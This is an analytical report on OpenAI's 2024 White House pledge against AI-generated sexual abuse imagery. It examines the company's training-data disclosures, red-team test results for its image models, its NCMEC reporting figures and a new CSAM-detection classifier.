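# OpenAI's September 2024 White House pledge against AI-enabled image-based sexual abuse

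## What OpenAI promised in September 2024

On 12 September 2024 the Biden White House announced that OpenAI and five other organisations had made voluntary commitments against AI-generated sexual images of children and non-consenting adults. OpenAI agreed to responsibly source its training data (the images, video and text from which a model learns), to stress-test its models, and to remove nude images from training data where appropriate. The announcement marked the 30th anniversary of the Violence Against Women Act, which Joe Biden had introduced as a senator. The White House did not assign a regulator or auditor to check the results.

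### Image-based sexual abuse and how image models produce it

The White House used "image-based sexual abuse" as an umbrella term. It covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and, for adults, non-consensual intimate images (NCII), whether they come from a camera or an AI model. NCII are nude or sexual images of an identifiable adult, made or shared without that person's consent. CSAM shows the sexual abuse or sexualisation of a child. The scholars Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley coined the umbrella term, according to the National Network to End Domestic Violence's press release *Companies, Civil Society, Academics Announce Voluntary Principles to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (2024). Activists prefer such terms to "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" wrongly implies that the person in the picture agreed to it.

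People can use an image model for abuse even if its developer did not build it for that. The model learns to associate words with visual patterns from a very large collection of pictures, most of them with captions. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists several general-purpose image collections in which researchers have found pornography, NCII or known CSAM, including LAION-5B and ImageNet. A model trained on such a collection can reproduce what it has learned when a user asks for it. If the user also uploads a photograph of a real person, the model adds a generated body to the face in the photograph.

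Filtering training data helps, but Ding and colleagues cite research in which models could still generate CSAM afterward. One reason is that a model can combine things it learned separately, such as adult nudity and the appearance of children. Developers therefore also test a model's output and put filters around the model. OpenAI is well placed to do this because people can use its image models only through its own services or its programming interface. This closed access also keeps outsiders from inspecting the training data.

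The White House did not say how much a picture must show to count as "intimate". Ding and colleagues cite WIRED's finding that people had used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to turn photographs of clothed women into images of them in bikinis. These images are sexualised and made without the women's consent, but they contain no nudity, so readers can reasonably disagree about whether the pledge covers them.

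### The three commitments

Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Common Crawl, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first commitment, to "responsibly sourcing their datasets and safeguarding them from image-based sexual abuse". Common Crawl made none of the other commitments. ABC News, in *Tech companies commit to fighting harmful AI sexual imagery*, described it as a repository of data from the open internet and a key source for training chatbots and image generators.

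In the second commitment, Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to build "feedback loops and iterative stress-testing strategies" into their development processes, to guard against models that output image-based sexual abuse. Stress-testing, also called red-teaming, means deliberately trying to make a model produce forbidden output. A feedback loop means using the testers' findings to improve the model or its safeguards.

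The same five companies made the third commitment, to remove nude images from their training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model". This covers much more than abuse material, since many nude images are lawful. The reasoning is presumably that a model trained on few nude images will be worse at producing them. Common Crawl's absence from the testing commitment is natural because it builds no generative models. But it does supply training data, and it could have agreed to remove nude images from it. Because it did not, that work is left to the companies that train on its data.

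Google, Meta, Stability AI, Midjourney, xAI and Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux models, were among the largest developers of image models, but they signed none of the three commitments. The White House announcement did credit Google with changes to its search engine, and Meta with steps such as removing around 63,000 Instagram accounts used to attempt financial sextortion. Anthropic signed but had little at stake over model outputs. Its *Progress on our Child Safety Commitments* (2025) stated that its Claude models did not generate images or videos. OpenAI, by contrast, was selling image generation when it signed.

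### What would count as keeping or breaking them

The qualifier about the model's purpose applies only to the removal of nude images; OpenAI made the commitments on sourcing and stress-testing without exception. The White House set no deadline, reporting requirement or penalty for any of the three commitments, and no threshold, such as a share of forbidden images that a company's safeguards must catch. It also did not specify whether the commitments apply to models that the companies had already trained.

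Hinchliffe and Ajemian (2024) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft join White House commitment to prevent AI deepfakes* that the companies were responsible for holding themselves to their commitments. Jennifer Klein, director of the White House Gender Policy Council, told them that the announcement was valuable partly because it named the abuse and acknowledged it as real harm. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, told The 19th (2024) that voluntary commitments can let companies set the standards by which others judge them, though she also considered them among the most efficient tools available while Congress was failing to legislate. Nicole Gill of the campaign group Accountable Tech noted that the commitments had no enforcement mechanism and few resources for follow-up.

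Even so, the wording allows some tests. OpenAI would keep the sourcing commitment if it knew where its images came from, avoided collections known to hold abuse material, and screened the rest. It would break the commitment by training on a collection it knew was contaminated, or by not screening at all. The 19th reports that the Stanford Internet Observatory found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in one of the largest open datasets, which many people had already downloaded or used for training. Screening works better for CSAM than for NCII. Software can compare files with lists of known abuse images, but a nude picture of an adult usually looks the same whether or not the person agreed to it. To keep NCII out, a developer has to rely on licensed sources with records of consent or remove all nude images, and here the first commitment overlaps with the third.

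The testing commitment is a promise about process. OpenAI would breach it by releasing an image model without testing whether it can generate sexually abusive images, or by leaving a known weakness unfixed through repeated releases. A single abusive image from an OpenAI model would not be a breach, because the White House spoke of reducing the risk of such images. Outsiders can test the models themselves, but they depend on what OpenAI publishes to learn about its process.

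The promise to remove nude images is the hardest to break because OpenAI decides what is appropriate, and some purposes require nudity in the data. For example, a classifier that labels images as sexual or not, so that software can block the sexual ones, has to learn from examples of both. Nonnecke told The 19th that she wanted to see how the five companies would carry out the removal, given the difficulty of taking out harmful images while keeping those of scientific or artistic value. The clearest breach would be if OpenAI trained a general-purpose image generator on large amounts of nudity with no reason for keeping it. If OpenAI gave a reason, the pledge would provide no standard for judging whether it was good.

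### The call to action and Safety by Design

The pledge followed a White House call to action of 23 May 2024, in which Klein and Prabhakar (2024), the latter then director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked industry for voluntary commitments, including from payment processors, app stores, cloud providers and search engines. They wanted payment firms to cut off sites devoted to image-based sexual abuse, and cloud providers and app stores to curb apps marketed for making sexual images of people without consent. They did not mention training data. The September announcement thus shifted the effort from the businesses around abusive apps to the companies that build the models.

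Much of the language for that step already existed. In April 2024 OpenAI had joined Safety by Design, a set of principles from All Tech Is Human and Thorn (2024), a nonprofit that builds technology to defend children from sexual abuse. OpenAI (2024) promised to "responsibly source our training datasets" and to "incorporate feedback loops and iterative stress-testing strategies". The White House published almost the same words five months later. Google, Meta and Stability AI were not on the September list, but they had signed the same principles.

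The April principles deal only with children. The September pledge extended OpenAI's commitments to adult victims and the removal of nude images. On CSAM, however, the April text is firmer. In it, OpenAI committed to detect and remove CSAM from its training data and report confirmed cases to the authorities, and it agreed with the other signatories to release progress updates every year. The September text has no equivalent for NCII, on which OpenAI had made no earlier promise.

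### The audit of the 2023 commitments

No one appears to have published an audit of the September 2024 pledge. The nearest equivalent is a study of an earlier, broader set of promises. In 2023, 15 companies, including OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on AI safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided those commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies based on each company's own disclosures up to 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed on about three quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53.3%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83.3% (25 of 30 indicators).

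That score does not measure the 2024 pledge, because none of the 30 indicators covers nude images in training data or tests for sexual output. OpenAI earned full marks for red-teaming, but the 2023 text emphasizes risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and bias. OpenAI also earned the point for protecting children, but the standard was low. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct undermined them. Meta got the same point for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

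Wang and colleagues note that the 2024 commitments adopt some of their recommendations. They had criticised the 2023 commitments for asking the same of companies with very different businesses, and they found that the 2024 commitments tailor obligations to each company's role. Their argument for public verification is more relevant to OpenAI. They argue that when a company makes a public promise but discloses little, the public cannot tell whether it changed anything. They suggest that each signatory publish a transparency report six months after signing, describing what it did on each commitment. For the September 2024 pledge, that report would have been due in March 2025, but the White House had not asked for one.

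### The change of administration and the Take It Down Act

On 20 January 2025, the day he took office, Donald Trump dissolved the Gender Policy Council, the White House office that had championed the pledge, through the White House's *Executive Order 14168* (2025). The order does not mention the pledge. Trump also rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues observe that this did not undo the 2023 commitments. The same should be true of the pledge, which was not based on an executive order. At least one other signatory, Anthropic, seems to have treated the pledge as still in effect. People of Color in Tech (2025) reported that Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from its website but left up those on image-based sexual abuse. For OpenAI, the pledge remains a public promise, which the company later restated.

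U.S. law now addresses some of the same abuse as the pledge. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, or to threaten to do so, under conditions that differ for adults and minors. The act also covers "digital forgeries", which are intimate images made or altered with AI or other technology that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. Publishing such an image carries up to two years in prison if it shows an adult and up to three if it shows a minor. Platforms that mainly host user content must remove an intimate image, and any known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request.

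The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal duty. When the duty took effect on 19 May 2026, the FTC (2026) said its chairman had written to 15 major platforms, not including OpenAI, to remind them of the deadline. A day later, the agency warned "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs into nude pictures. In the warning letter, the FTC (2026) cites penalties of up to $53,088 per violation and faults the services for having no way to request removal. It does not ask them to change how they train or test their models.

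The act gives the FTC no basis for asking. It doesn't cover training data or require anyone to test a model, and a person who makes a forged image commits no offence under it unless they publish the image or threaten to. The Congressional Research Service noted in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) that the act's removal provisions mention only "intimate visual depictions", so a court might hold that they exclude digital forgeries, though the definitions also support including them. It is also doubtful that a chatbot that returns a picture privately to one user meets the act's main definition of a platform, which is a service that "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content".

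Other laws overlap more with the pledge. PBS noted in its coverage of the call to action that federal law already prohibited making and possessing sexual images of children, even fake ones. A developer that knowingly kept CSAM in a dataset would therefore risk breaking the law as well as the pledge. The law on images of adults is much less settled. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and found that several make it a crime to create such images but don't clearly define whether the creator is the person who typed the request, the company that runs the app, or the developer that trained the model.

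## What OpenAI has disclosed about its training data

Nearly all the evidence on OpenAI's two data commitments, responsible sourcing and the removal of nude images, comes from OpenAI itself. Since 2022 the company has repeatedly described filtering out sexually explicit images, and it says it removes child sexual abuse material. In its main public statements, it has not said that it removes images just because they contain nudity, and the pledge does not require it to.

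### How developers screen a training set

Developers usually look first for images that investigators have already identified as child sexual abuse. Software computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each file and compares it with a list of hashes of known abuse images. Some types of hash still match after someone resizes or lightly edits the picture. A new image will not be on the list, so developers also run classifiers, which estimate whether a picture is sexual or shows a child.

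A classifier scores each image, and the developer discards those that score above a chosen cut-off. A low cut-off catches most of the forbidden images (high recall) but also discards many harmless ones.

OpenAI has explained this sequence more clearly for images that users upload than for training data. In its 2024 report under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI said it checks all images and videos uploaded to its consumer services against known hashes and runs classifiers from Thorn on them. A human moderator then reviews what the classifiers flag. These checks can stop an abusive upload but don't change what a model has already learned.

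### The December 2024 letter to senators

OpenAI gave its most direct account of the pledge in a 20 December 2024 letter to Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Rick Scott, who had written to the company about non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Chan Park, OpenAI's head of policy and partnerships for the US and Canada, told them that the company was proud to have signed the White House commitments and Thorn's Safety by Design principles. In the letter's only sentence on training data, Park (2024) wrote that OpenAI would "filter and remove unwanted content, including sexually explicit material, during model training" and continue after release.

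Most of the letter concerns safeguards around the models. OpenAI used Thorn's Safer software to detect CSAM that users tried to upload to its image tools. In the first half of 2024, the company reported 3,252 pieces of content and filed 947 reports with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such material. It also checked image uploads in all its products against hashes from NCMEC's Take It Down program, except for customers who met strict conditions for an exemption. Through that program, which is separate from the 2025 act of the same name, people submit hashes of nude or sexual pictures taken of them before they turned 18. It does not cover pictures taken in adulthood. Park named no similar list for adults, although the senators had written about NCII.

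Park added that OpenAI trained its models to refuse many sexual requests and prohibited erotic content in all its tools. The company later planned to relax that rule for adults' conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI also offered developers a free tool for screening prompts and outputs. For Sora, the video generator it had released on 9 December, OpenAI let only some users upload pictures or videos of people and barred uploads that showed minors. It had testers try to make sexual deepfakes, attached data identifying each video as AI-generated, and opened a public form for reporting abuse.

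Park told the senators a good deal about how OpenAI tried to block abusive requests, but very little about the two commitments on data. Park did not explain how OpenAI filtered its training data, how much it removed, or whether it had changed anything since signing the pledge three months earlier.

### How OpenAI's wording has varied

Eleven days before Park's letter, OpenAI made a narrower claim in its *Sora System Card* (2024), which said that the company had filtered all of Sora's datasets before training to remove "the most explicit, violent, or otherwise sensitive content". A filter for the most explicit images could leave in milder sexual images and ordinary nudity. Park's phrase, "sexually explicit material", has no such limit, but Park may have been summarising the same process less carefully.

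OpenAI came closest to restating the pledge in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), where it promised to source its training data responsibly and "safeguard them from image-based sexual abuse", almost the same wording as the White House text. It also said it detects and removes CSAM and other child sexual exploitation material from training data, and reports confirmed CSAM to the authorities. It had already promised to do this for CSAM in April 2024. OpenAI did not explain on this page how it keeps NCII out of its data.

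OpenAI's 2026 documents on its image models gave less detail. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April, has no section on training data. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September, has a short one, in which OpenAI says its classifiers "help prevent or reduce the use of harmful or sensitive content", including explicit material such as sexual content involving a minor. A newer version, GPT Image 2.6, was available by November, according to Artlist (2026), which offers OpenAI's image models to its subscribers.

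These differences do not show that OpenAI weakened its filters. The 2025 page is about children, the system cards are about particular models, and "reduce" may be more accurate than "remove", since no classifier catches everything. But all of these statements still allow for nude images that are not sexually explicit in the usual sense, such as life drawings or photographs from a nudist beach. The pledge lets OpenAI keep such images where it considers them appropriate, but none of these documents explains what it considers appropriate, so outsiders cannot check whether the company follows its own standard.

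OpenAI has also disclosed little about where its images come from. For Sora, it mentioned "industry-standard machine learning datasets", web crawls and material from partners, but did not name the datasets. The names matter because researchers have found abuse images in some widely used collections, including LAION-5B. For Images 2.5, the company listed only public information from the internet, information from third parties, and information from users, trainers and researchers. It had used nearly the same sentence for o3 and o4-mini, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave it zero for disclosing how it acquired those models' data. The public therefore cannot rule out that OpenAI used a contaminated collection, though none of this is evidence that it did.

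### What OpenAI filtered before the pledge

OpenAI described its filters in much more detail in 2022 than it has since it signed the pledge. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains how the company removed violent and sexual pictures from the hundreds of millions of captioned images it had collected for the DALL·E 2 image generator. Staff specified what they wanted to remove and gathered a few hundred images that did and did not fit. They trained classifiers on these, then improved the classifiers by having people label more images. Some were images the classifiers had flagged, which helped reduce false alarms, and others resembled images the classifiers had missed.

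OpenAI set the cut-off to catch as many unwanted images as possible, even if the filters also removed some acceptable ones, reasoning that it could always teach a model something new later but that making a model forget was much harder. To test the filters, it trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model, with the same settings, one on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit content when people asked for it, though OpenAI gave no figure for the difference.

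The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those pictures did not violate OpenAI's content policy. They also removed pictures of women more often than pictures of men. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions, and "man" 6% less. When OpenAI asked for pictures of "a ceo", the model trained on unfiltered data drew more men than women, and the model trained on filtered data drew almost only men. OpenAI suggested that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers might be biased.

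To correct this, OpenAI gave more weight in training to the kinds of images that the filters had made scarcer. It trained another classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset. A picture with an 80% chance of being from the unfiltered dataset received a weight of 0.8 divided by 0.2, or four, as though the model had seen it four times. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" in captions both came within 1% of their original values. OpenAI acknowledged that caption words are only a rough measure of bias, but the result suggests that a developer can filter heavily and still correct some of the bias that filtering introduces.

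A year later, OpenAI relaxed its general filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as "graphic sexualization", according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This gave it more training data and reduced the bias against generating women. An early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce what OpenAI called "racy" content, which could include nudity, so the company also relied on refusals, blocklists and classifiers that checked the finished image.

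This history makes it hard to credit the pledge with much new filtering. OpenAI was removing sexual images from training data two years before it signed, and it described Sora's filters as an extension of the ones it had built for DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. Since signing, it has said least about the parts of the pledge that were new, which covered adult victims and nude images. It may have tightened its filters without announcing it. The pledge may also have made it harder for OpenAI to abandon its existing filtering, a benefit that would be difficult to detect from outside. But it would not have ruled out a change like the one in 2023, since OpenAI had a reason for keeping more images.

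### Whether developers should remove all nudity

The argument for removing all nudity from training data is that a model can otherwise combine it with the appearance of children or a real person's face, and that screening cannot reliably separate nonconsensual intimate images from consensual ones. OpenAI's point about forgetting supports this approach, because it is easier to leave something out of training than to remove it from a finished model.

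However, research cited by Ding and colleagues showed that filtering is not sufficient for CSAM, and OpenAI found the same for adult content with the early DALL·E 3. Removing nudity makes abuse harder, but developers have to weigh that benefit against what they lose by removing it.

One loss is lawful work in medicine, art and anatomy, where nudity is often the point of the picture. This objection is a good one for some models but was weak for DALL·E 3. When the early version produced nudity in a medical context, OpenAI treated the images as violations of its content policy and used them to improve the system. If OpenAI won't let the model draw nude bodies for medical purposes, it has less reason to train the model on such images, though they may still help it draw clothed people accurately. The loss of ordinary pictures of women is better documented and affects everyone who uses the model.

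Developers also need sexual images to detect sexual images. For DALL·E 3's output classifier, OpenAI assembled 100,000 racy and 100,000 non-racy pictures. It then pasted pieces of the racy pictures into harmless ones to teach the classifier to notice small offending areas. On a set of 64 difficult images, this raised the share it caught from about 48% to 64%. This need justifies training classifiers on nudity, but a developer can still keep the same pictures out of its image generator's training data. The pledge's phrase about the purpose of the model makes good sense if it refers to this distinction. For generators, the case for removing most nudity seems stronger, as long as the developer also corrects for the resulting loss of images of women.

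### Disclosures under California and EU law

Two newer laws require OpenAI to publish information about its training data. California's has applied since 1 January 2026 (AGORA, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*) and requires only a "high-level summary" (quoted in PYMNTS, *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute*, 2026). OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* runs to a few paragraphs and does not mention sexual content. It refers readers to OpenAI's system cards, but the Images 2.0 card does not cover sexual content in the training data. The law firm Goodwin expected other developers to model their disclosures on the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic (*California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*, 2026).

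The EU's AI Act is more demanding, requiring developers of general-purpose models to complete a European Commission template with a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) discloses that the company used more than a billion images, as well as text from Common Crawl, another signatory of the sourcing commitment. It describes the kinds of websites OpenAI crawled but does not name the sites. GPT-6 Astra produces text, so the summary is only indirect evidence about OpenAI's image generators.

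In the template's section on removing illegal content, OpenAI wrote that its measures "may include" keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers. It did not mention lawful nude images, which fall outside that section. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, which grades these summaries, had already objected in *GPT-5.5* (2026) to the words "may include" in an earlier OpenAI summary. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) explains that a similar phrase of Microsoft's leaves people unable to tell whether the company took the step for a given model.

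OpenAI has also published summaries for two image models, GPT Images 2.0 and ChatGPT Images 2.5 Flare, according to AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*. AIAL's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* gives the data-processing section for Images 2.0 the same scores as GPT-6 Astra's, 90 out of 100 for transparency and 57 for usefulness. That suggests OpenAI disclosed no more about its filters for the image model than for the text model. AIAL could not find a summary for Sora 2, the successor to the video generator that Park described to the senators.

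## What tests and monitoring show about OpenAI's image and video models

OpenAI has met at least the minimum of its promise to stress-test. It ran prompts meant to produce forbidden images through its image models, published the results, and tested an older model on the same prompts for comparison. In its September 2026 test, the safeguards of the two newest models failed to block forbidden images for about 1% or fewer of the hostile sexual prompts. But OpenAI did not report a separate rate for nonconsensual intimate images in that test, and its most detailed monitoring figures concern children.

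### Where the safeguards act

In the system card for Images 2.0, OpenAI describes several checks on a request for a picture. Classifiers first read the written request, and the system refuses it if it breaks the rules, before it reaches the image model. If the request gets through, a second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies, examines the text and any uploaded pictures. This monitor can stop the process before the image model draws anything, and it also inspects the finished picture before the user sees it.

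The check on uploads is especially important for NCII because abusers often start with a photograph of a real person. A system that judges the photograph and the written request separately can miss a harmful combination, since the photograph may be innocent and the request vague. For Images 2.5, OpenAI added a check that analyses the pictures and the prompt together to catch malicious edits.

These checks don't change what the image model can generate, so a test of the whole system reveals little about whether OpenAI removed nude images from the training data. But because OpenAI keeps the model on its own servers, users can't simply switch the checks off.

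### The test of Images 2.0

Park's letter to senators mentioned attempts to make sexual deepfakes with Sora. For Images 2.0, OpenAI published detailed counts from an automated test. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce pictures that broke its policies, including those on violence and sexual content, and ran them through the model. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus judgment. It then determined which of the violating pictures its safeguards would have caught.

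OpenAI tested both the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons and can search the web before it draws.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image checks | 598 | 357 |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 | 222 |
| Caught by at least one of these | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
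| Missed | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

In standard mode, the safeguards caught 658 of the 685 violating pictures, a recall of 96.1%. The image checks caught 598 of these, and the prompt check caught the other 60. Without the prompt check, 87 violating pictures would have reached users instead of 27.

The safeguards missed one in eight violating pictures in thinking mode, compared with about one in 25 in standard mode. But the final result was almost the same in both modes, because the model drew fewer violating pictures in thinking mode. OpenAI had trained it to turn a hostile request into a safe picture. It drew so few violating pictures that OpenAI had to run the prompts again to collect enough to measure the safeguards' recall.

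Recall may be lower because the requests that got past the model were also harder for the safeguards to recognise. Whatever the reason, thinking mode depends more on the model itself declining to produce harmful images. If users found a way around that, the safeguards would probably catch a smaller share of the resulting images than in standard mode.

OpenAI did not break these numbers down by type of forbidden picture, so the 27 missed pictures could include many sexual images or none.

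### Sexual content in the test of Images 2.5

OpenAI published results by category for Images 2.5, which it released in September 2026 in two versions, Sunburst and Flare. It tested both versions and Images 2.0 with the same hostile prompts. In the sexual category, OpenAI found that a forbidden picture would have reached the user for 0.52% of prompts with Sunburst, 1.04% with Flare and 2.07% with Images 2.0.

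OpenAI did not state how many sexual prompts it used. The smallest number that fits these percentages is 193, which would mean one failure for Sunburst, two for Flare and four for Images 2.0. The other results in the category also fit that total. For Sunburst, for example, they would be 20 safe pictures and 172 blocked requests, in addition to the failure.

On those counts, Sunburst's apparent fourfold improvement over Images 2.0 is a difference of three pictures. OpenAI checked such differences with McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same prompts and considers only the prompts where their results differ. In the case most favourable to Sunburst, Images 2.0 also failed the one prompt that Sunburst failed, leaving three prompts that only the older model failed. If the two models were equally safe, all three would favour the same model a quarter of the time by chance.

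OpenAI reported no statistically significant difference in the share of prohibited images shown, for sexual content or any other category. The new models may be safer, but this test is too small to show that. Even if the 193 prompts were a random sample of similar prompts, Sunburst's true failure rate could be nearly 3%.

OpenAI's safeguards relied more heavily on blocking for sexual prompts than for other categories. Across all categories, Sunburst responded to 77% of the hostile prompts with a safe picture, and the safeguards blocked about 22%. For sexual prompts, it produced a safe picture only 10.4% of the time, and the safeguards blocked 89.1%. OpenAI did not separate requests it refused at the start from finished pictures it blocked, so outsiders can't tell how often the model drew something sexual. That number would have been useful evidence on whether OpenAI kept its promise to remove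 nude images from training data.

The results by category still give no separate figure for sexual pictures of real adults, the abuse at the centre of the pledge. OpenAI put "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" under "Other", together with religious figures, religious satire, attempts to get around the safeguards, and requests based on images. The failure rates for this category were 1.64% for Sunburst, 1.53% for Flare and 2.08% for Images 2.0. OpenAI did not specify whether a sexual picture of a real adult belongs there or in the sexual category. It could easily fix this by reporting such pictures separately.

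OpenAI also gave no separate result for sexual images of minors, although it said it runs several sets of tests for higher-risk categories involving minors. It did not report how often the safeguards block harmless requests either. A system can reach a very low failure rate by refusing almost everything, so a full assessment would need both rates.

The rates also depend on which prompts OpenAI chose and what its policies forbid. Images 2.0 had a failure rate of 0.87% in standard mode in its own April test, but 1.64% when OpenAI used it as the baseline in September. Harder prompts or different grading could explain the increase even if the safeguards did not weaken. If OpenAI's policies allow a picture that the person in it would consider abusive, the grader should count it as safe. The bikini edits that WIRED reported may be an example.

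OpenAI continues to release image models quickly. On 4 November, OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced a version with more precise editing and short animations, which give testers another kind of output to check. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for that model too, which covers safety evaluations and safeguards. Publishing a card with each release is reasonable evidence that testing has become a routine part of development, as the pledge requires.

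### Why the failure rates cannot be multiplied by total use

OpenAI says people create 4 billion images a week with its tools. Sunburst's 0.52% failure rate for sexual prompts can't be used to estimate how many of those images are forbidden sexual pictures, because OpenAI wrote every prompt in the test to provoke a violation, while most people ask for ordinary pictures.

The failure rate alone is not enough to estimate the real number, which also depends on how often people try to make forbidden pictures. If there were 4,000 attempts a week, or one for every million images, and 1% succeeded, the result would be 40 forbidden pictures a week. With 400,000 attempts, it would be 4,000. Both figures for attempts are invented.

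The success rate in real use may also differ from the test rate. People determined to make an abusive picture can try again after a refusal and may think of approaches that OpenAI's testers did not. But many real attempts are probably cruder than the test prompts, and OpenAI can suspend accounts that keep trying. A low failure rate is good evidence that the safeguards work against the kinds of prompts OpenAI tested, but it doesn't measure how much abuse gets through.

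### Legal limits on testing for CSAM

In its Images 2.0 test, OpenAI let the model draw forbidden pictures and then counted them. It could not safely test for CSAM this way, because the US ban covers even fake images and a tester who produced CSAM could be committing a crime. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* explains that federal law also requires US companies to report suspected CSAM when they become aware of it on their platforms and servers.

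Developers can still test indirectly by checking whether the system refuses a written request, without letting the image model act on it. They can also test separately for adult nudity and realistic children, the two things a model might combine. But these methods don't measure how often a model would produce CSAM if the earlier checks failed.

A developer needs real examples to test a classifier, and a partnership with NCMEC can help. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a partnership let OpenAI train and evaluate a classifier on access-controlled data from past cases. Independent researchers without that access can probe a model for sexual images of consenting adults, but for CSAM the public depends largely on what companies and NCMEC disclose.

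### What OpenAI's reports to NCMEC can show

The pledge also includes feedback loops, and OpenAI can learn what needs fixing partly by monitoring real use. Its reports to NCMEC are the best public record of how much suspected child abuse material it finds through that monitoring.

| Period | Reports | Pieces of content |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
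| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

According to the latest totals on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, the company filed about 134 times as many reports in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2024, but the amount of content reported grew only about 39-fold. The average report covered more than three pieces of content in 2024 and about one by 2025, so some of the growth in reports seems to reflect a change in how OpenAI files them.

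The amount of content is an imperfect measure too. In its report for the first half of 2025, OpenAI said it may report the same picture more than once if it finds it in different accounts. It also files supplemental reports when it has more information about especially serious cases, such as ongoing abuse of a child.

These counts include material that users uploaded and requests for abuse material, as Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* notes, so they don't measure how many abusive pictures OpenAI's models made. A user who uploads an old photograph of abuse can prompt a report even if no model generates anything. OpenAI's half-yearly report gives the two totals but doesn't separate uploads, requests and generated pictures.

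Such numbers can be badly misleading. NCMEC received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, and news coverage presented them as a flood of AI-generated abuse images. About 380,000 came from Amazon, which had been scanning its training data for known abuse material and said none of what it reported was AI-generated. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, traces the confusion to a single "Generative AI" checkbox on the reporting form, which companies tick for new AI-generated images but also for text requests and for known images found in training data. Amazon had also set its scan to be over-inclusive, so many of its matches were false alarms.

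NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was working on a more detailed form, but that companies largely decide how much information to provide. OpenAI could publish its own breakdown without waiting for the form. The number of generated pictures that its monitors caught only after a user had received them would be particularly useful, because it would measure actual failures of the safeguards.

Without a breakdown, the increase in reports could mean that more people are trying to abuse OpenAI's products, that more people are using them, or that OpenAI is detecting more abuse. It is not evidence that the safeguards are getting worse. It is also not strong evidence for the pledge, since the law requires these reports anyway. It shows that OpenAI is monitoring at scale. OpenAI's reports also seem adequate. It was not among the 12 companies that NCMEC named for leaving out the information needed to determine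 jurisdiction in more than half of their 2025 reports. That list, which was limited to companies that filed at least 100 reports, included Amazon AI Services and xAI.

A feedback loop also requires OpenAI to act on what it finds. The Images 2.0 card says OpenAI retrained its monitor to address feedback, and the Images 2.5 card says it also studied how harms arise in real use. The new check on prompts and uploads together looks like the kind of improvement such a study might produce. But OpenAI did not trace a particular weakness from its discovery to the results of the fix, so outsiders cannot verify most of the loop.

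### The November 2026 CSAM classifier

The best-documented improvement is a CSAM-detection classifier, which OpenAI released free to vetted organisations on 16 November 2026. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced it along with guidance for developers and support for investigators. The classifier separately flags images that may be AI-generated.

After comparing its new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that the new one would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 200 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 200, reducing false alarms from 800 to about 320. Human reviewers would have far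 fewer harmless private pictures to look at and could reach the abusive ones sooner.

This comparison does not show how many abusive images the classifier misses, because an image that neither tool flags appears in neither count. Early results from other companies measure different things. The AI company fal reported that its reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM, which measures false alarms, while SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which measures recall for that kind of image.

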